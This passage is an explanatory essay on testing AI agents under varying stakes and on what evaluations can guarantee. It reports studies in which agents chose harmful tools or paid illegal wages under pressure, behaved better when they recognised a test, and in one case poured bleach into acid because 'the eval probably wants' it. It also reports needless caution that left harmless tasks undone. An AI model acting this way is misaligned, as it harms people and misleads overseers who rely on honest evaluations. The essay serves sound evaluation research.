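This experiment measured effort, not misbehaviour, but it suggests that ranking bribes by a model's stated preferences may produce an order unrelated to how the model behaves. The largest bribe may then put no more pressure on the model than the smallest.

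### Where more pressure increased misbehaviour

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gives agents two tools for the same task: a safe one that returns errors and a harmful one that the instructions warn against using. It then adds pressure, such as a tight deadline, a shortage of resources or the prospect of more autonomy.

The four highlighted models, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all chose the harmful tool more often under high pressure than under none. The rate rose as the pressure grew, but faster for some models than for others. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0% of the time.

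*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that choose internet memes to post and earn points from upvotes. Some of the memes contain slurs, false claims or calls for violence. In the high-pressure version, an agent has to reach a target to stay in the simulated market. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under this pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39.1% to 60.9%. The increase appeared from the first round, so a tester wouldn't have to wait for the agents to suffer losses.

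In a follow-up experiment, the model advised a client instead of investing for itself. It chose harmful memes even more often, by an average of 9.1 points across the three models tested. So threatening the model's own survival increased misbehaviour, but it wasn't the worst case.

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), agents decide what wages to pay while a cost target becomes stricter every ten periods. The final target is 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the eight models then paid an illegal wage. In a matched control, where the target never fell below the legal minimum, every model stayed within the law.

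The violations began abruptly when the target exceeded what the law allowed. For these five models, the strictest target was the right one to test, because a tester who stopped at 2,400 yuan would have missed the violations in all of them.

The type of incentive may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. In the three studies where pressure increased misbehaviour, breaking a rule was, or seemed to be, a way to complete the assigned task. In GAIN and the audit study, the incentive was a personal benefit, which a model may recognise as a conflict of interest. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

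Even if misbehaviour always rose with pressure, there might be no single hardest scenario. Sehwag and colleagues found that model families differ in which kinds of pressure affect them most. A model would need a separate test for each kind, just as the van with separate limits for its hold and its roof needs a test for each limit.

### Obvious danger makes models more careful

Developers train models to refuse clearly harmful requests, and raising the stakes often makes the harm clearer. Higher stakes can therefore prevent misbehaviour, much as adding a fact can stop the restricted chase.

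Sehwag and colleagues tested this by changing only the harmful tool's name, keeping its function and the explicit warnings about its consequences the same. When the name included words such as "force privilege escalation", o4-mini misused the tool 15.8% of the time. With a harmless-sounding name, such as "enable direct log access mode", the rate was 59.3%. A tester who chose the more alarming name to make the test more serious would have seen only about a quarter of the misuse that occurred with the harmless-sounding one.

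Models can also be cautious about a type of place, whether or not it contains a hazard. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested models as robot controllers in a laboratory and a family kitchen, using some tasks with a hidden hazard and others that were harmless controls. When each task called for a single answer, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra left 19% and 24% of the harmless tasks uncompleted. Most of these were in the laboratory, where the models often stopped to ask how to dispose of harmless liquids.

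Alt interprets this as a fixed caution about certain kinds of scene rather than careful reasoning about the particular scene. If so, a laboratory full of dangerous chemicals could be an easier safety test than a kitchen, because the model is already cautious in laboratories.

This explanation doesn't require the model to suspect that it is being tested. The model may be just as careful in a real laboratory, so the test result can be accurate for that situation. The mistake is to assume that the result also covers situations where the danger is less obvious.

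### Extreme scenarios can look like tests

The other explanation is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, just as it might deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Four models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers found no sabotage in a sample of them. When it wrote out its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

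The researchers distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as one where a tool returns implausible results, from suspicion caused by a task that a model would rarely meet in ordinary use.

To separate these, they ran ordinary coding tasks in their simulated environment and asked the models to tell the results from records of real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Making the environment realistic therefore didn't remove the suspicion that the task caused.

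Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task may not invalidate a test. A model given the same task in real use would probably be just as suspicious, so it would behave as it did in the test. The test result is then correct for the extreme case, but one of the three premises may still fail, because a model that misbehaves in milder cases may not misbehave in the extreme one. If an unrealistic environment causes the suspicion, the third premise fails instead, because the model may behave worse when the same situation is real.

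Models can recognise tests even when the stakes aren't extreme. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as either standard evaluations at OpenAI or real ChatGPT conversations. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each group of evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The clues were often as simple as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called "solution.py".

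A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during the task. In evaluations designed to find misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned an evaluation of this kind in 1.2–26.8% of samples, depending on the group, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Williams and colleagues found rates much closer to real use when they replayed real conversations and had the model write a new reply.

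Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how models' own values bias their answers. It found that this bias fell greatly for almost all the models tested when each prompt began by saying that it was part of an evaluation.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes other evidence as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that explicit reasoning about being tested had little effect on how open-weight models behaved on benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that such reasoning made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark.

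The robot experiments also gave mixed results. Where Alt could read a model's reasoning on the hazardous tasks, the model showed suspicion of a test in 19% of episodes that called for a single answer, but in only 6% of those where it controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of those where it didn't. Some scenes might both arouse suspicion and make the safe choice easier, so suspicion may not have caused the whole difference.

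In one episode, recognising a test gave DeepSeek a reason to misbehave. An operator told its robot to pour bleach into hydrochloric acid, which releases toxic chlorine gas. The model reasoned that this was a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

### A model in which a moderate case is worst

A simple calculation shows how recognition can hide the worst case. Let s measure how extreme a scenario is, from 0 for an ordinary one to 1 for the most extreme. Suppose that:

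- the model recognises the scenario as a test with probability s;
- if it doesn't recognise a test, it misbehaves with probability 0.2 + 0.6s;
- if it does recognise one, it never misbehaves.

The overall rate of misbehaviour is then

(1 − s)(0.2 + 0.6s)

| Extremity, s | Chance of recognition | Misbehaviour if unrecognised | Overall misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 1/3 | 33% | 40% | 27% |
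| 2/3 | 67% | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The formula expands to 0.2 + 0.4s − 0.6s². Its slope, 0.4 − 1.2s, is zero at s = 1/3, where the rate peaks at about 27%. The most extreme test shows no misbehaviour, although the model misbehaves in a fifth of ordinary cases.

Which case is worst in real use depends on what makes the model suspicious. If extreme situations make it as suspicious in real use as in testing, the last column also describes real use, and the moderate case is the worst. If only the test environment makes it suspicious, the third column describes real use. The extreme case is then the worst, with 80% misbehaviour, although it produces none in testing.

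The calculation also assumes that recognition prevents all misbehaviour, which the robot that poured the bleach contradicts. Suppose instead that a model that recognises a test still misbehaves, but only r times as often as it otherwise would. The overall rate becomes

(1 − s + rs)(0.2 + 0.6s)

If r is at least 4/7, or about 57%, this rate rises until s = 1, and the most extreme test is again the worst case. DeepSeek's rates of 24% and 39% give an r of about 62%, just above that threshold. With that value, the most extreme test would find misbehaviour in 49% of runs. Whether evaluation awareness makes an extreme test misleading therefore depends on how quickly recognition increases with the stakes and how much it changes the model's behaviour.

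### Testing a range of stakes

A high-stakes test is still useful. If the model misbehaves, the tester has found a real failure, even if the model suspected a test. If it behaves well, that is evidence that it would behave well in similar high-stakes situations, provided the test environment is realistic.

High-stakes situations can matter most even if misbehaviour is more common elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 27% of moderate cases, at a cost of £1,000 each time, and in 1% of extreme cases, at a cost of £10 million each time. The average cost is £270 per moderate case and £100,000 per extreme case. A tester who looked only for the highest rate of misbehaviour would concentrate on the moderate cases, even though they cost far less on average.

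Testing several levels of stakes can reveal a peak in misbehaviour that testing only the highest level would miss. In the worked example, ten runs at s = 1/3 have about a 95% chance of showing at least one instance of misbehaviour, while no number of runs at s = 1 would show any. Locating the peak takes many more runs. A tester needs about 600 runs at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 20% and 27%.

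The range should include mild pressure, which may be enough to change a model's behaviour. In Alt's experiments, when a model declined a hazardous task, the operator replied up to three times, first with a reassurance, then with an appeal to authority, and finally by describing the consequences of declining and repeating the request. In 74% of the episodes where a model gave way, it did so after the reassurance alone. Strong pressure was therefore often unnecessary, although the experiments can't show which reply would have worked best by itself, because the reassurance always came first.

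A tester should also record how often the model recognises runs at each level as tests. In the worked example, 27% of runs at s = 1/3 show misbehaviour, and the model recognises a third of the runs as tests. All the misbehaviour comes from the other two-thirds, so the misbehaviour rate among unrecognised runs is 40%. This correction is impossible at s = 1, because the model recognises every run as a test.

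In practice, a tester sees that a model has recognised a test only if the model says so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without saying that they suspected a test.

It also helps to vary how obvious the harm is separately from how severe it is. Sehwag and colleagues did this by renaming a tool while leaving its effects unchanged. If a tester raises both together, misbehaviour could fall because the harm is more severe or just because it is more obvious.

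Two experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that other conditions can change the effect of the stakes. Testing three levels of stakes with only one kind of feedback could miss that the effect reverses under another kind. Testing each level with three kinds of feedback makes nine combinations, or 5,400 runs at 600 runs each.

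## What can tests guarantee about a system that is not monotone?

Some systems that are not monotone still fit the methods described so far. A network that is the difference of two monotone ones needs two evaluations per box, and a state machine with a known maximum number of states has a finite test set. For other systems, testers have to make a different assumption or accept a weaker guarantee. The first four methods in the table are ordered roughly from strongest guarantee to weakest. The last method applies to a rule that surrounds the model, so it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

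| Method | What has to be true | What a good result shows | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded rate of change | The output changes by at most a known amount per unit of distance | No failure within a known distance of each test | Grows exponentially with the number of inputs |
| Random sampling | Tests are independent draws from the inputs that occur in use | The failure rate is probably below a limit | About 3 divided by the limit |
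| Adaptive audit | The auditor is good at finding weak groups | This auditor's search did not end in a failing group | At least a budget set in advance |
| Boundary search | The simulator resembles the real world | Examples of conditions that are nearly unsafe | As many as the tester can afford |
| Fixed outside limit | Nothing gets round the rule | The system never takes a forbidden action | One attempt per kind of forbidden action |

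### Bounded rate of change

Suppose a model's inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and a risk score above 1 counts as a failure. Suppose also that the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, where distance is the largest change in any single input. If a test returns 0.7, the score can't reach 1 at any input less than 0.15 away, so all those inputs are safe. The maximum rate, here 2, is a Lipschitz bound, written L.

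To certify all inputs, a tester can divide the cube of possible inputs into cells of side 0.1 and test the centre of each. No point in a cell is more than 0.05 from the centre, so the score anywhere in the cell is at most 0.1 higher than at the centre. A score of 0.9 or less at the centre therefore certifies the whole cell. With two input variables there are 10² = 100 cells, and with ten there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion. At a thousand tests a second, ten billion tests take almost four months. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input variables, which would take 10³⁰⁷² tests.

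The tester can't skip cells, because an untested centre could score 1.1 even if the neighbouring centres score 0.9, without exceeding the limit on how fast the score can change. If a centre scores 0.95, the test neither finds a failure nor certifies the cell, so the tester must divide the cell further. With ten inputs, halving each side produces 1,024 smaller cells.

In practice, researchers rarely try to cover the whole cube. They certify a ball around each input the model actually receives. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the formula for a classifier, which picks the category with the highest score. Its choice can't change within a distance of

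(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

where distance is now the ordinary straight-line kind. The √2 appears because a change in the input can lower one score and raise the other at once. With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and an L of 1, the radius is about 0.99. The model produces these scores anyway, so the certificate needs no extra test.

Such a certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If a classifier confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

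The certificate also depends on knowing L. A network's overall bound is at most the product of its layers' bounds, but that product can be far too high. Thirty layers that could each double a change give a bound of about a billion, even if no single input causes all thirty doublings. Computing the exact value is NP-hard. Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe this flaw in a common estimation method, which approaches the true value from below.

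### Rates of change in large models

Designers can avoid these problems by building networks from layers whose bound is exactly 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this for image classifiers with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, its largest model labelled 57.0% of the test images correctly. For 41.2% of the images, the label was both correct and certified to a radius of at least 36/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius equals a change of 36 of the 255 steps in one colour value of one pixel. A version trained for a radius of 1 was correct on 41.0% and certifiably correct on 22.4%.

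It is harder to bound how fast a language model's output can change with its input, because language models use attention. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no finite bound when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. If the inputs stay within a fixed range, a bound exists, but it depends on the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) measured the rate of change near particular texts and found that it grew roughly with the fourth root of the length on real text, and with the square root on text chosen to be difficult. If a text were 10,000 times as long, the rate would be about 10 times as high for real text and 100 times as high for the difficult text.

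*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) changes the attention mechanism so that a Lipschitz bound exists, then enforces it throughout training. The largest models had 145 million parameters, which is small by current standards. With a bound of 10, the model predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to certify anything useful. The true maximum rate at which that model's output changes with its input may be far lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

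As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that anyone had certified at radii comparable to those for older image networks. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) presents a newer design with a provable Lipschitz bound of 1 for changes to the query while the rest of the context stays fixed.

Even a small bound would be of limited use for text, because a single edit, such as inserting "not", can change the right answer.

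### Random sampling

Sampling gives a guarantee without any knowledge of how the system works. If a system fails on a share p of the inputs it receives, n independent draws from those inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 draws, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If all 300 draws pass, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. The confidence level describes the method, since all 300 draws would pass in fewer than 5% of such tests if the true rate were above 1%.

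*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 as the exact number of draws needed for a limit of 1%. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. These numbers are the same whether the system has two inputs or a billion, which is the main advantage of sampling over covering the inputs with cells.

The draws have to be independent. Thirty prompts reworded ten ways each are not 300 independent tests, because a model that handles one rewording will often handle the others. A developer who fixes every failure and runs the same 300 prompts again can't use the formula either, because the model has now been changed to pass those prompts.

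Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that passes once may fail the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that many safety tests take only one answer per prompt, and argues that even hundreds may be too few to show how often a model misbehaves on that prompt. The 300 draws put an upper limit on the overall failure rate across both prompts and answers, but not on the rate for any one prompt.

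A random sample with no failures does not rule out failure on an input that someone has chosen. Suppose a model reveals private data whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, which appears in one ordinary prompt in a million. A test of 300 randomly drawn prompts has a 99.97% chance of missing it. The tester would then correctly conclude that the failure rate on ordinary prompts is below 1%, but an attacker who knows the phrase could extract the data every time.

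A change in who uses the system can also invalidate the test result. Suppose the model fails on every question in Welsh, and Welsh makes up 0.5% of the test prompts. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%. If the company sells the model to a Welsh council where 40% of the questions are in Welsh, the rate there is at least 40%. A tester can allow for limited changes, because if no kind of input becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of k. If the failure rate is at most 1% in testing and k is 5, it is at most 5% in use. In the Welsh example k is 80, so the same 1% limit would allow a failure rate of up to 80%.

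Rare failures are hard to rule out even when the inputs stay the same. Kaur calculates what a tester should conclude from a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench safety benchmark. The clean result reduces the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of nearly 14, but it reduces the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3.

### Adaptive testing

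A skilled auditor can get much more evidence per test by looking for weaknesses than by drawing inputs at random. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure reduces the odds only by a factor of 1.5. The strength of the evidence from a failed attack therefore depends on the attack's success rate against both safe and unsafe models.

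Auditors also tend to choose each case after seeing earlier results, and to stop when they feel they have seen enough. This invalidates ordinary significance tests, because an auditor who checks for significance after every case will eventually get a "significant" result by chance, even if the system is fine.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) solve this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. They test the claim that the system reaches a target accuracy in every group of inputs above a certain size. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against whichever group looks weakest.

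Suppose the target is 80% and the auditor starts with a stake of 1, betting that the true accuracy is 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the accuracy is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain, and at a higher accuracy the auditor can expect to lose. In either case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however the auditor picks the cases and whenever the audit stops. Eight wrong and eight right answers bring the stake to 25.6, enough to reject the claim at the usual 5% level.

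In their experiments, an auditor who already knew the weak group sometimes needed only 15 to 25 cases to expose it. They also audited a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time, above the 83% target, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without knowing each case's category.

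Passing an audit is a weaker result than failing one. The auditor sets a budget in advance, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method has more than a 5% chance of declaring a pass before the budget runs out. A pass then lets the auditor reject the claim that their strategy settles on a failing group. It certifies the system itself only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the strategy always settles on a failing group when there is one. In the experiments, auditors with weak strategies often passed systems in which the researchers had planted a failure.

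The experiments counted only groups that made up at least 5% of the inputs. If a phrase appears in one prompt in a million, the prompts containing it form a far smaller group, so even a perfect auditor of this kind could ignore them.

### Searching for the edge of the safe region

Testers who know that a system fails in some conditions may want to find where those conditions begin. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, looked for this boundary in a simulated self-driving car. The car was unsafe if it came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front.

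Whether a misread image causes danger depends on the road. The researchers therefore varied the driving scenario, such as the weather and the shape of the road, together with the output of the car's obstacle detector. They set that output directly instead of testing one particular detector, so that their results would still apply after the detector's makers retrained it. Each complete test case consisted of 29 numbers or settings.

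The simulator moved pedestrians at random, and small changes could alter the outcome, so they didn't expect a sharp line between safe and unsafe. They counted a case as on the boundary if about 10% of similar cases were unsafe. Their method keeps one population of scenarios and another of detector outputs. It pairs scenarios with outputs, simulates each pair, and breeds new members of both populations from those closest to the boundary.

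Each search used 1,300 simulations and took about two and a half days. On average, the method found about 40 distinct cases where the estimated share of unsafe neighbours was within 5 percentage points of the 10% target. A standard genetic algorithm found fewer, and random search found very few. With a tolerance of 3 points, however, the genetic algorithm found about 12 cases and the new method found none. No method found a case within 1 point, because 1,300 simulations were too few to estimate the share that precisely.

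These cases only sample the boundary, so they don't prove that the search found all of it, or that the conditions between two safe cases are safe. Covering 29 dimensions with cells of side 0.1 would take 10²⁹ tests. The search also allowed for at most two detected obstacles, moving in straight lines across the image, and a real road may differ from the simulator in ways that matter. Sharifi and colleagues note that formal methods can provide guarantees here, but only for restricted kinds of network, and that these methods may classify so many safe conditions as unsafe that the car becomes impractical.

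A map of the boundary can still be useful while the car is driving. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Sharifi's 2024 thesis, describes monitors that check a learned component's outputs and block any that could be dangerous. When a monitor blocks an output, the car switches to a simpler, trusted component or stops at the side of the road. These monitors are also learned models, so they can fail to forecast a violation.

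### Fixed limits outside the model

An operator can also restrict a model with a rule that isn't learned. Suppose each action an AI agent might take needs certain permissions, and the rule allows an action only if the agent has all of them. Removing a permission then never enlarges the set of allowed actions:

1. Let P be a set of permissions and Q a smaller set, with some of P removed.
2. If the rule allows an action under Q, every permission the action needs is in Q.
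3. Everything in Q is also in P, so the rule allows the action under P too.

The rule is therefore monotone, and the set of all permissions is the greatest element. With ten permissions there are 1,024 possible sets. If the rule blocks an attempt to wipe the backups with all ten switched on, it also blocks that attempt under the other 1,023 sets. The same is true of plans with several steps, because the rule allows a plan only if it allows every step. If leaking customer records requires permission both to read them and to send email, removing either permission prevents the leak.

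The model's choice among the allowed actions need not be monotone. Suppose an agent has to free disk space and can archive old files or delete them. With both permissions, it archives them. If a cautious operator removes the permission to archive, the agent may delete them instead. The rule allowed deletion all along, so the worst allowed action hasn't changed, but the actual outcome is worse. A test of the agent with every permission would have shown only harmless archiving.

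A fixed limit certifies that the system won't take a forbidden action, whatever the model does and whatever input it receives. If every plan allowed with all the permissions is acceptable, so is every plan allowed with fewer. We can't infer from this how often the agent chooses well, or whether it can still do its job.

Limits on spending and physical force work in the same way and have the same weakness. A robot with a lower maximum grip force can never squeeze harder than before, but it may drop a jar it would otherwise have held. Limiting what the robot does doesn't prevent harm from what it fails to do. A limit can also cover the wrong quantity. For example, a cap of £500 per payment allows ten payments of £400 in a day, which a cap of £500 per day would prevent.

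Exceptions can make the rule itself non-monotone. Suppose an agent needs a manager's approval for refunds, unless it can't ask because it lacks permission to send messages. Removing that permission then lets the agent issue refunds without approval. An engineer can find such exceptions by reading the rule, which is far easier than analysing the model. The engineer also has to check that every action passes through the rule, because an agent that finds a flaw in the software enforcing the rule can bypass it.

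### Is "every input" too much to ask?

Someone might object that no learned system works on every input and that nobody needs it to. People accept human drivers even though they sometimes crash. Brau and colleagues observe that the small changes that fool image classifiers are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance. Guarantees also reduce performance, as the drop from 39.4% to 21.2% in the transformer experiment illustrates. On this view, testers should measure how often a system fails in ordinary use and decide whether that is acceptable.

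Estimating the failure rate from random samples is reasonable when nobody is trying to cause a failure. If a model fails on one ordinary prompt in a million, a million ordinary prompts cause about one failure. But an adversary can search for a failing prompt, use it a thousand times and publish it for others. The failure rate in use then depends on how hard the prompt is to find, which random sampling doesn't measure.

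Testing a defence against known attacks doesn't guarantee that it is robust either. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence withstands existing attacks and then fails against stronger or better-tuned ones. A formal guarantee avoids this only if its assumptions hold for real attacks. SmoothLLM, a defence for language models, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each, and combines the responses. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. In experiments, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, so the paper replaces the assumption with a probability of failure and derives a weaker, more realistic guarantee.

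Even when adversaries may choose the inputs, not every task needs a guarantee of perfection. A bank could let an AI agent answer customers' questions and accept a measured rate of mistakes. But if the agent can also transfer money, one successful attack could empty an account. For transfers, the bank can require a guarantee on every input and enforce it with a fixed daily limit, which holds even for a prompt that no tester thought of.
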